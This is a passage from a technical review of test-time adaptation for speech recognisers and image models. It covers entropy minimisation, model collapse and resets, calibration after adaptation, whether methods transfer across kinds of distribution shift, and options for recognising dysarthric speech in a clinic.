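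Dong and colleagues explicitly assume that class frequencies stay the same. A related problem arises even within one recording. A short sentence contains only some of the letters, so moving its average features towards the training average can favour the letters it contains most. Their method therefore also compares features letter by letter. It has to use the model's own guesses as labels, and it gives this comparison less weight when the guesses look unreliable.

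### Entropy minimisation step by step

Entropy minimisation changes a model to lower the entropy of its predictions, for example from 0.97 bits (two classes at 60% and 40%) to 0.08 bits (99% and 1%). This makes the predictions more confident and, if it works, more often right. Tent, a method for images from 2020, was the first to do this by updating the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of batch normalisation, according to Dong and colleagues. Its basic form has five steps:

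1. Receive a batch of unlabelled inputs and normalise the features with the batch's own mean and variance.
2. Predict the class probabilities and compute their average entropy.
3. Calculate how a small change in each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ would affect that entropy.
4. Change them slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Keep the changes and continue with the next batch.

The mathematics is simple for two classes. Let $a$ be the first class's score minus the second's, and $p$ the resulting probability of the first class. With entropy $H$ in natural units,

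$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,p(1-p)$$

Entropy falls when the leading class, whichever of the two it is, extends its lead. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so each prediction pushes the model further towards the class that already leads. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 82% and fades towards certainty. The method can still correct errors because all inputs share the same parameters. If most predictions are right, the changes that strengthen them may also correct wrong predictions on similar inputs.

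Later methods are designed to learn only from good predictions. EATA skips redundant inputs and those whose predictions have high entropy, and it penalises changes to parameters that matter for the original task. SAR leaves out inputs that would cause unusually large updates. When Dong and colleagues applied EATA to a recogniser with 32 possible tokens, they set the entropy limit at the value for four equally likely tokens. Such a filter removes doubtful predictions but not confident mistakes, so the wrong word in "what Apple trained at" would probably pass.

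Filtering can still help. *SLM-TTA* (2025) adapted a language model that accepts speech and tested it on read audiobooks. Without a filter, the word error rate (WER) fell from 5.83% to 5.23%, then rose to 5.49% as adaptation continued. With a filter set to a confidence threshold of 0.8, the WER kept falling, to 4.99%.

### Adapting to one recording at a time

Speech recognisers usually receive one recording at a time, and recordings differ too much to form a useful batch. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes SUTA as the first single-utterance method for speech. SUTA adapts the model to one recording over several steps, lowering the entropy of the transcript, and then transcribes the recording with the adapted model. It then restores the original parameters, so an error on one patient's recording cannot affect the next patient's transcript.

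SUTA was designed for CTC models. In Whisper, where each token also depends on the earlier ones, a change in the model also changes which transcripts it is likely to generate. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derive the correct gradient. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability of a whole transcript $y$ under parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{H}(y)$ the sum of the entropies at each of its tokens. Then

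$$\nabla_\theta H = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\hat{H}(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) + \nabla_\theta \hat{H}(y)\right]$$

The first term shifts probability towards transcripts with lower entropy. The second makes the model more certain at each token of the transcripts it has generated. Earlier speech methods used only the second term and applied it to a single transcript, formed by choosing the most likely token at each step.

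For each recording, Huang and colleagues generate 16 candidate transcripts, update only the layer normalisation parameters, and generate new candidates. After ten rounds they transcribe the recording and reset the model. On ten kinds of noise, their best version cut the average word error rate (WER) of Whisper-base, a small model, from 22.53% to 19.15%, while the older form cut it only to 21.91%. On English with a Spanish accent, the new version lowered the WER from 18.31% to 15.19%, but the older form raised it to 19.47%.

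Part of this gain comes from comparing several candidate transcripts, which an operator can do without adaptation. On one kind of noise, this comparison alone cut the word error rate from 27.37% to 24.72%, and adaptation brought it to 23.16%. On Polish, the comparison alone did better than adaptation (22.08% against 23.2%). Adaptation also cut the large Whisper model's error rate on the same kind of noise, from 8.54% to 7.56%, so the benefit isn't limited to weak models.

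Evidence on dysarthric speech is less encouraging. *Advancing Sentence-Level Dysarthric Audio-Visual Speech Recognition via Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that use sound and lip movements on eight Mandarin speakers, resetting the model after every utterance. Adaptation lowered the character error rate (CER) by only 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points in a system already fine-tuned on other dysarthric speakers, and by 0.9 to 46.9 points in a system with no dysarthric training. The largest gain was for a severely affected speaker, whose CER fell from 146.5% to 99.6%. Adaptation must have removed much of the invented text, but the transcripts were still useless. The lowest CER for any speaker was still 47.1%.

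The number of steps also matters. For one speaker, updating only the layer normalisation parameters cut the CER from 58.9% to 49.4% after three steps, but it rose to 54.6% after ten. Updating all the parameters, at a much lower learning rate, gave the best result at ten steps. An operator without transcripts can't tell when to stop, because entropy may keep falling after the error rate starts to rise.

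### How a model collapses

If a model keeps its changes from one input to the next, its mistakes can accumulate. For example, a model might score three patients, with a positive score meaning "ill", and have only one adjustable parameter, an offset added to every score. It correctly scores the first patient, who is ill, +1 and the second, who is healthy, −1. The third is healthy but scores +2, a confident mistake.

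By the formula above, the three patients push the offset by +0.20, −0.20 and +0.21. The pushes from the two correct predictions cancel, so the wrong prediction raises the offset. As the offset rises, the second patient's score approaches zero, and so does that patient's downward push. Once the offset passes 1, the model labels all three patients ill, and all three push the offset further up. Entropy approaches its minimum of zero even though two of the three labels are wrong.

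Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, define model collapse as accumulated errors making a model predict only a few classes for all inputs. The equivalent for a speech recogniser is an empty transcript or one repeated character. Dong and colleagues counted such transcripts on a stream of noisy recordings. When their method minimised only entropy and carried its state over, 37.5% of transcripts were empty or repeated one character, and the WER was 49.6%, compared with 34.2% without adaptation. Adding a penalty for average features far from those of clean speech reduced the share of such transcripts to 0.61% and the WER to 25.5%.

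### Resets and long streams of speech

Dong and colleagues also compared several ways of carrying information from one recording to the next. The table gives WERs for two recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and the larger HuBERT. CHiME-3 contains speech in buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets, and CommonVoice contains sentences that volunteers with many accents read into their own devices.

| Method | wav2vec 2.0, CHiME-3 (mixed) | wav2vec 2.0, CommonVoice | HuBERT, CommonVoice |
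|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.2% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| SUTA, reset after every recording | 26.8% | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| SUTA without resets | 32.6% | 135.0% | 90.0% |
| DSUTA, reset when a shift is detected | 24.1% | 36.1% | 27.4% |
| E-BATS, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged | 24.3% | 30.6% | 20.1% |

Without resets, SUTA made CommonVoice transcripts nearly worthless, although it took only one adaptation step per recording instead of ten. DSUTA and E-BATS gained from earlier recordings on CHiME-3, where the same noises recur. But on CommonVoice, where the speaker and device keep changing, DSUTA did worse than no adaptation on the better recogniser. A clinic's telephone line, with a different patient on each call, is probably more like CommonVoice than CHiME-3, so resetting after every recording is the safer choice there.

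Longer streams make collapse more likely. In *Dynamic Model-bank Test-time Adaptation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran wav2vec 2.0 on 10,000 recordings whose background noise changed every 20 to 500 recordings. The word error rate was 61.0% without adaptation, 53.3% when the model adapted but reset after every recording, and 100.3% when it adapted and never reset. The DSUTA method reached 35.8% when it reset after detecting a change and 45.2% when it reset at fixed intervals.

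Their own method, which had a WER of 35.0%, keeps a bank of several adapted versions of the model. For each recording, it selects versions that are confident and whose predictions stay stable when the audio is slightly altered, for example in pitch or volume. It averages their predictions and then updates the selected versions. It also replaces versions that have had too many updates or have gone unused for too long. Without these replacements, the WER rose to 44.5%. Dropping the stability check raised it to 40.5%, while dropping the confidence check raised it only to 36.0%. This difference fits the earlier evidence that confidence is a poor guide on unfamiliar speech. The noise was artificial and the recogniser dates from 2020, so the method still needs tests on real recordings and newer systems.

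Adaptation that carries over between inputs doesn't always cause collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods on a stream of 256 batches of altered photographs and found no sustained decline. Tent's accuracy on one kind of noise rose from 74.37% to 76.37% when the noise returned after 160 other batches. But a batch of varied images gives a steadier signal than one recording, and a stable result over 256 batches is weak evidence about months of use. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) recommends testing on streams of different lengths for this reason. It examines a common safeguard in which the model learns from a "teacher", a slowly updated average of its own past versions. This works on streams of the usual length, but errors still accumulate on longer ones. A teacher that never changes often prevented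 collapse, though it sometimes slowed adaptation.

Resets also erase what the model has learned about recurring conditions. Lim and colleagues criticise resets at fixed intervals because they happen regardless of the actual risk of collapse. They propose resetting only parts of the model, and only when the risk is high. An operator then needs a reliable sign of collapse, a problem covered in the section on monitoring.

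### Memory, time and forgetting

Updating parameters takes a lot of memory because the computer must keep the network's intermediate values until it has calculated every change. In tests with HuBERT by Dong and colleagues, the four strongest methods that update parameters needed 6 to 12 gigabytes for a 30-second clip. E-BATS needed about 1.9 gigabytes for 35 seconds. It freezes the model and adds a single list of numbers to the features of each recording. To find a good list, it tries 50 candidates at a time, keeps those that lower its loss, and samples new ones near them. This search avoids calculating gradients but adds a delay, which Dong and colleagues say could be a problem when an immediate response is needed.

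Adaptation also takes time. In the tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, transcribing 2,893 recordings took 115 seconds without adaptation, 803 seconds with SUTA and a reset after each recording, and 735 seconds with the model bank. A clinic could accept the delay more easily for overnight transcription than for live captions.

A model that adapts to new conditions may do worse on the old ones, which is called forgetting. Behera, Easow and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training for Speech Enhancement*, measured this in a model that removes noise from recordings. To adapt the model during use without clean speech, they added more noise to each noisy recording and trained the model to recover the recording as it had arrived. Keeping the resulting changes raised a standard speech quality score on the new recordings from 2.981 to 3.145, but lowered it on the original test set from 3.126 to 3.065.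 When they updated only the network's bias terms (the constants that it adds at each layer), the gain was 0.107 and the loss 0.033. The forgetting was mild, but the benefit outside the laboratory was also small, with an overall quality score on real recordings rising only from 3.007 to 3.013 out of 5.

The usual protection against forgetting is to mix in original training data. When San Roman and colleagues trained only on eight hours of new speakers, the error on the original speakers rose from 9.06% to 9.57%. Drawing half the batches from the original data reduced it to 8.89%. But operators rarely have the provider's training data. Another solution is to keep everything new in a separate store. In *Continual Residual Memory for Gradient-Free Test-Time Adaptation in Speech Enhancement* (2026), Shan, Wang and colleagues freeze all the parameters of a noise-removal system and let only a memory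 of earlier recordings change. They report better scores than the unadapted system on all seven measures. Since nothing else changes, emptying the memory should restore the original behaviour.

### Confidence after adaptation

Entropy minimisation raises confidence whether or not accuracy improves, so it can undermine any rule that relies on confidence scores. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with its accuracy:

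$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into group $b$. Suppose, for simplicity, that all predictions fall into one group. Before adaptation the model is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 75%, an error of 5 points. Afterwards it is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 90%. Its answers have improved, but its calibration error has tripled.

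Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, observed a threefold increase of this kind when Tent adapted an image classifier to a single, unchanging type of noise. The error rose steadily with continued updates. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by one constant chosen on labelled data. It assumes that the model and inputs stay the same, but adaptation changes the model with every batch. Nam and colleagues found that, even with a fixed model, the first and last 1,000 images of a changing stream had similar calibration errors of about 20% but very different patterns of over- and underconfidence, so no single constant would suit both.

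One proposed method replaces the confidence score with a test of stability. It slightly changes the mean and spread of an image's early features, which mostly affects the image's style rather than its content, and repeats the prediction. If 18 of 20 altered versions receive the same label as the original, the initial confidence is 0.90. The method then lowers this figure if the model shows signs of collapse, because a collapsed model gives every image the same label and would therefore appear stable. Compared with conventional remedies, the method reduced calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points across several adaptation techniques. The tests covered only image classifiers.

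A clinic that sends low-confidence transcripts to staff therefore needs a new confidence threshold once the recogniser starts to adapt. If the recogniser carries its changes from one recording to the next, the new threshold may also become outdated within days. If it resets after every recording, it applies the same procedure each time, so the clinic can set the threshold once, using the adapted recogniser's output on labelled recordings, and keep it while its patients and equipment stay similar.

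## Whether a method that handles one kind of shift handles another

Much of the evidence for test-time adaptation comes from recordings with added noise and photographs with added blur. Researchers call this a corruption shift, because the signal gets worse but the content stays the same. A clinic's patients are an example of a natural shift, which comes from new people, places, styles or sources. A method that works on noise may do nothing for unfamiliar voices, and testing it on the same model under both shifts would show whether it does.

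### More than twenty methods on one image model

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 adaptation methods on three groups of test images, using the same version of CLIP throughout. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and it classifies a photograph by comparing it with a sentence such as "a photo of a cat" for each possible class. The natural-shift group has four variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, sketches, renditions such as artworks, and ordinary photographs that standard models get wrong (ImageNet-A). The fine-grained group has ten datasets with classes such as aircraft models, pet breeds and types of land seen from a satellite. The corruption group has ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and fog, at the highest of five strengths.

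| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Fine-grained classes | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| TPS | A small offset to each class's text features | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| OnZeta | Stored estimates, such as how common each class is | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| Tent | Scale and shift in the normalisation layers | 57.55% | 64.29% | 26.94% |
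| SAR | As Tent, but skips unreliable images | 57.47% | 63.93% | 31.62% |
| DeYO | As Tent, with a stricter choice of images | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |
| R-TPT | The wording of the text, as a list of numbers | 59.63% | 63.95% | 4.54% |

A different method leads in each column. DeYO raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on corrupted images, but by less than one point on natural shifts and fine-grained classes. OnZeta led on fine-grained classes, where the five best methods all store information from earlier images.

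Huang and colleagues attribute DeYO's result to the kind of change involved. Noise and blur alter the low-level statistics of an image, which alters the internal features that the normalisation layers rescale, so adjusting these layers can undo part of the damage. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar aircraft has ordinary statistics, but the model hasn't learned which shape goes with which name, and rescaling can't supply that information. Other aircraft photographs in the stream can help a little, because similar ones probably belong to the same class, but even OnZeta raised accuracy on aircraft only from 23.76% to 27.33%. Huang and colleagues cite Burns and Steinhardt (2021), who found that aligning features through normalisation works best for shifts in local image statistics and helps little with more abstract ones.

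This explanation fits DeYO better than it fits Tent. Tent adjusts the same kind of layer but gained only 1.4 points on corruptions, less than TPS or OnZeta. SAR and DeYO differ from Tent largely in which images they learn from, so access to the normalisation layers evidently isn't enough without a good way of choosing images.

The result also depends on the model. BATCLIP, which adapts the normalisation layers in CLIP's image and text parts, raised accuracy on corruptions to 30.91% on the version in the table. On an older design, ResNet-50, it cut accuracy on corruptions from 11.26% to 3.20% and on natural shifts from 40.71% to 19.88%.

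R-TPT's fall to 4.54% is weak evidence about how it handles corruptions. Huang and colleagues do not explain the fall, but they state in their appendix that their evaluation of R-TPT includes an adversarial attack on the images. If that attack was active in the corruption runs and not in the natural ones, the two figures aren't comparable. The ImageNet-A results also look inconsistent. R-TPT beat the unadapted model on one version of CLIP (53.11% against 47.87%) and did far worse on two others (18.72% against 29.51%, and 15.99% against 28.33%).

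BCA, which updates stored statistics for each class, is a better example of failed transfer because none of its listed settings includes an attack. It gained 8 points on ImageNet-A, lost 10 on sketches and fell to 3.93% on corruptions.

### Harder shifts supply worse evidence

TPT, the method on which R-TPT builds, makes 64 versions of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it. It keeps the 10% on which CLIP is most confident and adjusts the text prompt to make the average prediction on them more confident. TPT left average accuracy on corrupted images almost unchanged at 25.55%, but accuracy fell from 13.25% to 8.86% on Gaussian noise and rose from 33.04% to 35.35% on pixelated images. ZERO, which changes no parameters and combines the most confident predictions across the versions, gained 3.7 points on natural shifts and lost 9.5 on Gaussian noise.

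A likely reason is that CLIP correctly classifies only about one in eight noisy images, so many of its confident predictions on the altered versions must be wrong. A method that relies on those predictions will reinforce the errors.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. TPT normally restores the original prompt after each image. They removed this reset, ran TPT on the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A and recorded its accuracy on each successive group of 500. Accuracy fell from 50.6% on the first group to 8.8% on the fifth and 3.3% on the last. They then used the correct labels to choose which versions of each image TPT learned from, changing nothing else. When TPT learned only from versions that CLIP had classified correctly, its accuracy was 64.1% at the start and 65.8% at the end. Replacing a fifth of these with misclassified versions made little difference (63.6% at the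 end). When they replaced half, accuracy was 29.4% on the first group and never exceeded 4% afterwards.

Operators can't make such a selection because they have no labels. But the experiment indicates that wrong evidence caused the collapse, and that continued updating was harmless while most of the evidence was right. A method that runs safely without resets on mild noise could therefore collapse on a harder shift, although the researchers tested this on only one dataset. HisTPT, a related method that also uses stored information from earlier images, did not collapse without resets. Its accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, but on average this was no better than without adaptation.

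The order in which classes arrive also matters. When Huang and colleagues grouped images of the same class together, most methods performed about as well as unadapted CLIP. Two methods designed for such streams benefited from the grouping. In the most extreme case, with all the images of a class in one block, StatA reached 53.51% and MOON, which some of the same researchers developed, reached 71.02%.

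### Emotion, children's voices and noise removal

The pattern can also be tested outside images, on speech. In *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dong, Jia and Dang (2026) ran 11 methods on a classifier that labels the emotion in a recording. They used two collections: IEMOCAP, in which ten people act out scripts and improvise, and RAVDESS, in which 24 actors say two fixed sentences with various emotions. They tested three kinds of shift: speakers absent from the training data, training on scripted speech and testing on improvised speech, and training on one collection and testing on the other. The table gives accuracy for four of the methods.

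| Method | New speakers, IEMOCAP | New speakers, RAVDESS | Scripted to improvised | New collection, RAVDESS | New collection, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.1% | 72.5% | 51.3% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| SUTA | 66.6% | 70.7% | 48.3% | 31.1% | 48.9% |
| FOA | 67.6% | 73.8% | 51.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| LAME | 67.2% | 70.4% | 51.5% | 28.7% | 49.6% |
| T3A | 67.1% | 72.5% | 51.1% | 43.8% | 50.2% |

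T3A recomputes a typical example of each emotion from the new recordings the classifier is most confident about. It gained 6 points in one column of the results and almost nothing in the others. LAME favors giving similar recordings the same label. It tied for the best result on improvised speech, with a gain of 0.2 points, but lost 9.1 points on RAVDESS when the classifier was trained on the other collection.

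SUTA, which lowers the entropy of each prediction, reduced word errors on noisy recordings in the tests described earlier, but here it lost accuracy in all five columns. The task had changed as well as the shift, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the loss. Dong and colleagues argue that minimising entropy assumes a single correct label, whereas a voice can sound both sad and angry. They chose each method's settings by a search but don't say which data they used. If they used labels from the test recordings, even the small gains are overstated.

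When a speech recogniser is used on children's speech, the task stays the same but the speakers change. In *Examining Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Child Speech Recognition*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied SUTA and a similar method, SGEM, to speech recognisers. Both methods significantly improved recognition, on average and across individual children, even in recognisers already fine-tuned on children's speech. The benefit may be limited for sounds that aren't words. This is the best evidence here that a method that helps with noise can also help with unfamiliar voices.

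Speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings, seems to reverse the pattern in images. Raichle, Edinger and Yang (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Domain Invariant Embedding Transformation*, trained two enhancement models on English speech mixed with one collection of background noise, then tested an adaptation method, LaDen, on recordings with new noise, new speakers or new languages. LaDen adjusts a model's normalisation and output layers so that its output resembles an estimate of clean speech. The researchers report that it did not help when only the noise was new. With the simpler model, it consistently improved perceived quality for new speakers and languages. With the stronger model, CMGAN, it improved perceived quality for new languages but reduced it for new speakers.

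The most likely reason is that the models already handled new noise well. On PESQ, a standard estimate of how good speech sounds to listeners, the unadapted CMGAN scored 2.701 on recordings with new noise. A version trained directly on such recordings scored only 2.763, so adaptation could add little. In a separate comparison in the paper, the simpler model did gain slightly on new noise (1.974 to 2.033), but it gained more when speakers and noise both changed (2.424 to 2.591). When a method doesn't help under one shift, the reason may be only that the model already handled that shift well.

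One component of LaDen carried over well to new speakers. It estimates clean speech by multiplying a recording's features by a fixed matrix, which Raichle and colleagues fitted on the original speakers and noise. For the new speakers, it raised the features' average similarity to those of clean speech from 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

### A shift in scaling alone

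In *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift*, Chien, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify speech sounds from the magnetic fields of one person's brain while they listened to audiobooks. The validation and test sets contain the same recordings, but the researchers standardised the validation set with the mean and spread of the training data, and the test set with its own. The two sets differ only in scaling, so comparing results on them isolates what normalisation can repair.

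They then trained the same network with instance normalisation, which rescales each half-second window separately. They measured performance by the F1 score, which penalises both missed sounds and false detections and here counts each of 39 sounds equally. The score rose from 47.47% to 60.95% on the test set, which is scaled differently from the training set, but fell from 71.95% to 62.75% on the validation set, which is scaled like the training set. As one would expect, rescaling almost eliminated the shift in scaling. The experiment included no new person and no new kind of speech, so it doesn't show whether instance normalisation would help with either.

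Other results from the same project bear on transfer more directly, because the organisers of a competition had kept back a further recording. To reduce noise, Chien and colleagues averaged 100 windows of the same sound. Drawing new averages ten times in each training pass instead of once raised the test score from 44.28% to 47.47%, and the score on the hidden recording from 21.60% to 35.40%. One set of random alterations to the training data raised the test score even more, from 39.53% to 47.74%, but cut the hidden score from 13.20% to 3.60%. A researcher with only the test set would have chosen the wrong one. (None of these scores reflects live use, because averaging requires knowing in advance which windows contain the same sound. On single windows, the network with instance normalisation scored 4.00%.)

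The clinic's question remains open. None of these studies of speech and brain signals includes dysarthric speech. The test on eight Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, described earlier, used different recognisers from the tests on noise, so the two sets of results can't show how much of a gain on noise carries over to dysarthric speech. One reason for caution is that, in the measurements described earlier, a change of speaking style moved a speech model's average features far less than noise did. A direct answer would require testing one method on one recogniser with both noisy typical speech and dysarthric speech.

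### Streams that mix several shifts

In use, different shifts occur together. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, built three streams of images to represent this. The first mixes the 15 corruptions, the second adds sketches, artworks and the photographs of ImageNet-A, and the third also adds unaltered ImageNet photographs. They used a conventional image classifier instead of CLIP.

| Method | Corruptions only | Corruptions and natural shifts | With unaltered images added |
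|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.52% | 54.18% | 55.92% |
| DeYO | 63.97% | 61.66% | 62.90% |
| MoETTA | 67.20% | 65.12% | 66.15% |

DeYO's average accuracy is almost as high on the broader stream as on corruptions alone, but 89% of the images in the broader stream are corrupted, so they largely determine that average. If DeYO did as well on them as it did in the corruption-only stream, its accuracy on the natural shifts must have been about 42%, compared with 43% without adaptation. The same kind of calculation gives about 84% on the unaltered photographs, compared with 85% without adaptation. These are estimates, because mixing in other images may have changed DeYO's results on the corrupted ones. They agree with the CLIP benchmark, where DeYO gained a lot on corruptions and almost nothing elsewhere.

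MoETTA keeps several versions of the scale and shift in each normalisation layer and chooses one for each image. Fan and colleagues designed it this way because the changes that Tent learned from different corruptions pointed in partly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 and values near zero for some pairs. By the same estimate as for DeYO, MoETTA's accuracy on the natural shifts was about 47%, a gain of about 5 points. However, its settings differed between streams, with nine versions for corruptions alone and eleven for the other streams.

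Settings can matter more than the choice of method. Fan and colleagues chose each competing method's learning rate by its accuracy on the corruption-only stream, using labels that an operator wouldn't have. Of the four rates they tried for DeYO, the best gave 63.9% accuracy and the highest rate gave 34.1%, 21 points worse than no adaptation. Using a larger network can also lower accuracy. On the stream with unaltered images, EATA reached 63.2% with one classifier but 1.4% with a larger version of it.

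Chance also affects the results when the model adapts to one image at a time. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on one kind of blur, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The final entropy was nearly the same in every run, between 0.241 and 0.249, so an operator without labels couldn't have told a good run from a bad one. They propose adapting several copies of the normalisation parameters, keeping the copies distinct and averaging their predictions, and report improvements of 3 to 4% under mixed shifts. Larger batches make the results steadier. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, which used 64 images at a time, the standard deviation of DeYO's accuracy across three seeds was below 0.1 points.

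### A transfer test

These results suggest how an operator, or a provider acting for one, could test whether a method transfers:

1. Collect labelled examples of each kind of shift that the system is likely to meet. Add a set of ordinary, unshifted inputs and a stream that mixes everything in realistic proportions.
2. Before testing on one kind of shift, choose the learning rate, thresholds and number of steps using only the other kinds, and leave the shift under test out of the mixed stream used for tuning.
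3. Run every method on the same model, and include a run without adaptation. Repeat each run with several random seeds and input orders.
4. Record the change from no adaptation in each cell of a table of methods by shifts. Break the mixed stream down by kind of input as well.
5. Report the worst cell next to the average.

A method may need different settings for different kinds of shift. In the CLIP benchmark, A-TPT used a weight of 10 on natural shifts and 80 on fine-grained classes, as its original paper had recommended. An operator who doesn't know which shift is coming can't tell which weight to use. A poor setting can also cancel the benefit of adaptation. TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A ranged from 47.4% to 52.7% depending on the learning rate, compared with 47.9% without adaptation.

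Huang and colleagues' published figures fill part of such a table. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the worst test set in its group. The benchmark has 30 test sets: ImageNet itself, four natural shifts, ten fine-grained datasets and 15 corruptions. DeYO has no row because the benchmark gives only its averages.

| Method | Unshifted | Natural, worst of 4 | Fine-grained, worst of 10 | Corruptions, worst of 15 | Mixed stream | Worst cell |
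|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECALP | +3.46 | +1.25 | −0.04 | +3.28 | not tested | −0.04 |
| BATCLIP | +0.20 | −1.75 | −1.81 | 0.00 | not tested | −1.81 |
| OnZeta | +4.40 | +0.68 | −2.19 | +1.88 | not tested | −2.19 |
| TPS | +3.57 | +3.15 | −7.52 | −2.84 | not tested | −7.52 |
| ZERO | +2.22 | +1.64 | −4.82 | −9.76 | not tested | −9.76 |

The methods compare differently on their worst results than on their averages. TPS had the highest average gain on natural shifts and a positive average on fine-grained classes, but it lost 7.5 points on pet breeds. ECALP, which stores the features of earlier images and lets similar images influence each other's labels, did not have the highest average in any of the three groups, but it never lost more than 0.04 points on any test set. Its average gains were 3.0 points on natural shifts and about 4.3 on both fine-grained classes and corruptions. When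 the researchers switched to ResNet-50, ECALP also improved on unadapted CLIP on every natural and fine-grained dataset, and on corruptions on average.

Huang and colleagues conclude that no approach is best under every shift, and their figures support this. But an operator who can't predict the shift may not need the best method for each. ECALP's corruption average is 5 points below DeYO's, which could be acceptable if it avoids large losses elsewhere. The empty column is still a serious gap. ECALP was run on each test set separately, so its store never held sketches, noisy photographs and satellite images together. Its settings also came from earlier work on similar benchmarks, which falls short of the second step.

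For the clinic, the columns could be typical speech, typical speech with waiting-room noise, mild dysarthria, severe dysarthria, stuttering, and an ordinary day's mix of calls. Each cell would give the change in word error rate, with a confidence interval computed by resampling speakers. Suppose 5% of calls come from people with severe dysarthria, and a method cuts the error rate by 2 percentage points for everyone else but raises it by 20 for them. The average over all calls would still improve by 0.9 points, so the harm would be visible only in the severe dysarthria column.

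## Adapting speech recognisers to atypical speakers

The unlabelled methods described earlier need no transcription, but on dysarthric speech their gains were small or left the transcripts unusable. With transcribed recordings, a provider or a well-equipped clinic can do more. The options differ in how much speech the patient must record, which matters because many people with speech disorders tire quickly. Some need no recordings from the patient, because they alter the sound or train the recogniser on other people's speech. Others need one recording or a few transcribed sentences, and a personal model needs anything from fifty phrases to many hours of reading aloud. The error rates below come from different speakers and recognisers, so most of them show what a method changed within one study and can't be used to rank methods across studies.

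### Converting the speech before recognition

In *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion to Improve ASR on Dysarthric Speech*, El Hajal, Hermann and colleagues (2025) make dysarthric speech more typical before passing it to the recogniser. Their program, which needs no transcripts, first counts syllables per second. Severely affected speakers in the TORGO dataset produced about two and speakers without dysarthria almost four, so the program speeds up the slow recordings. It then replaces each short piece of sound with an average of the eight most similar pieces from an audiobook narrator. The result keeps the original sequence of sounds but has the narrator's voice and pace.

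A recogniser trained from scratch on converted speech had a word error rate of 15.9% on sentences from new speakers, compared with 31.2% for one trained on the original recordings. About two fifths of this improvement came from encoding and decoding the audio without changing its rhythm or voice. The recogniser used a language model built from all the TORGO sentences, which made the test sentences easier to guess.

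The same conversions reduced the accuracy of a small version of Whisper that the researchers had fine-tuned on dysarthric speech. Its WER rose from 29.6% to 36.3% or 39.5%, depending on how the program measured pace. El Hajal and colleagues suggest that Whisper had already learned to handle many voices, and that fine-tuning had trained it to handle slow speech.

Conversion therefore matters most to operators who can't retrain their recogniser. In an earlier paper, *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion of Dysarthric to Healthy Speech for ASR* (2025), the same group gave converted speech to an unadapted recogniser. Changing the rhythm improved recognition, especially for the more severely affected speakers, though the group called the resulting accuracy unsatisfactory in its later paper. A clinic could convert patients' speech before sending it to a commercial service, but it would have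 to check that conversion doesn't make mildly affected patients harder to transcribe.

### Giving the model clinical context

The audio-language models that Moure and colleagues tested made no use of a speaker's diagnosis or clinical ratings. The researchers then tried to teach two of them to do so, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

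$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix $W$ with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. If $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows, training adjusts only the 4,000 numbers in $B$ and $A$.

Fine-tuning on speech alone cut Voxtral-Small's word error rate (WER) from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers absent from the training data. Fine-tuning on a mixture of recordings with and without clinical profiles, and then supplying the full profile, gave 6.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Gemma-4-E2B, a smaller model, each approach cut the WER from 30.2% to 20.4%. False profiles worked as well as true ones on Voxtral. On Gemma, true profiles lowered the WER by at most about 0.4 percentage points more than false ones did.

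The profile did seem to help with the hardest recordings. It cut Voxtral's WER by 11.7 points on recordings where the WER was above 40% without it, but slightly raised the WER on easier ones. However, an operator can't pick out the hard recordings without correct transcripts, and none of the substitutes that Moure and colleagues tried captured this gain. Part of the gain may also be a selection effect, because some of those recordings had a high WER only by chance. Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement, so on this evidence a clinic has little reason to send diagnoses to a recogniser.

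### Fine-tuning on many speakers

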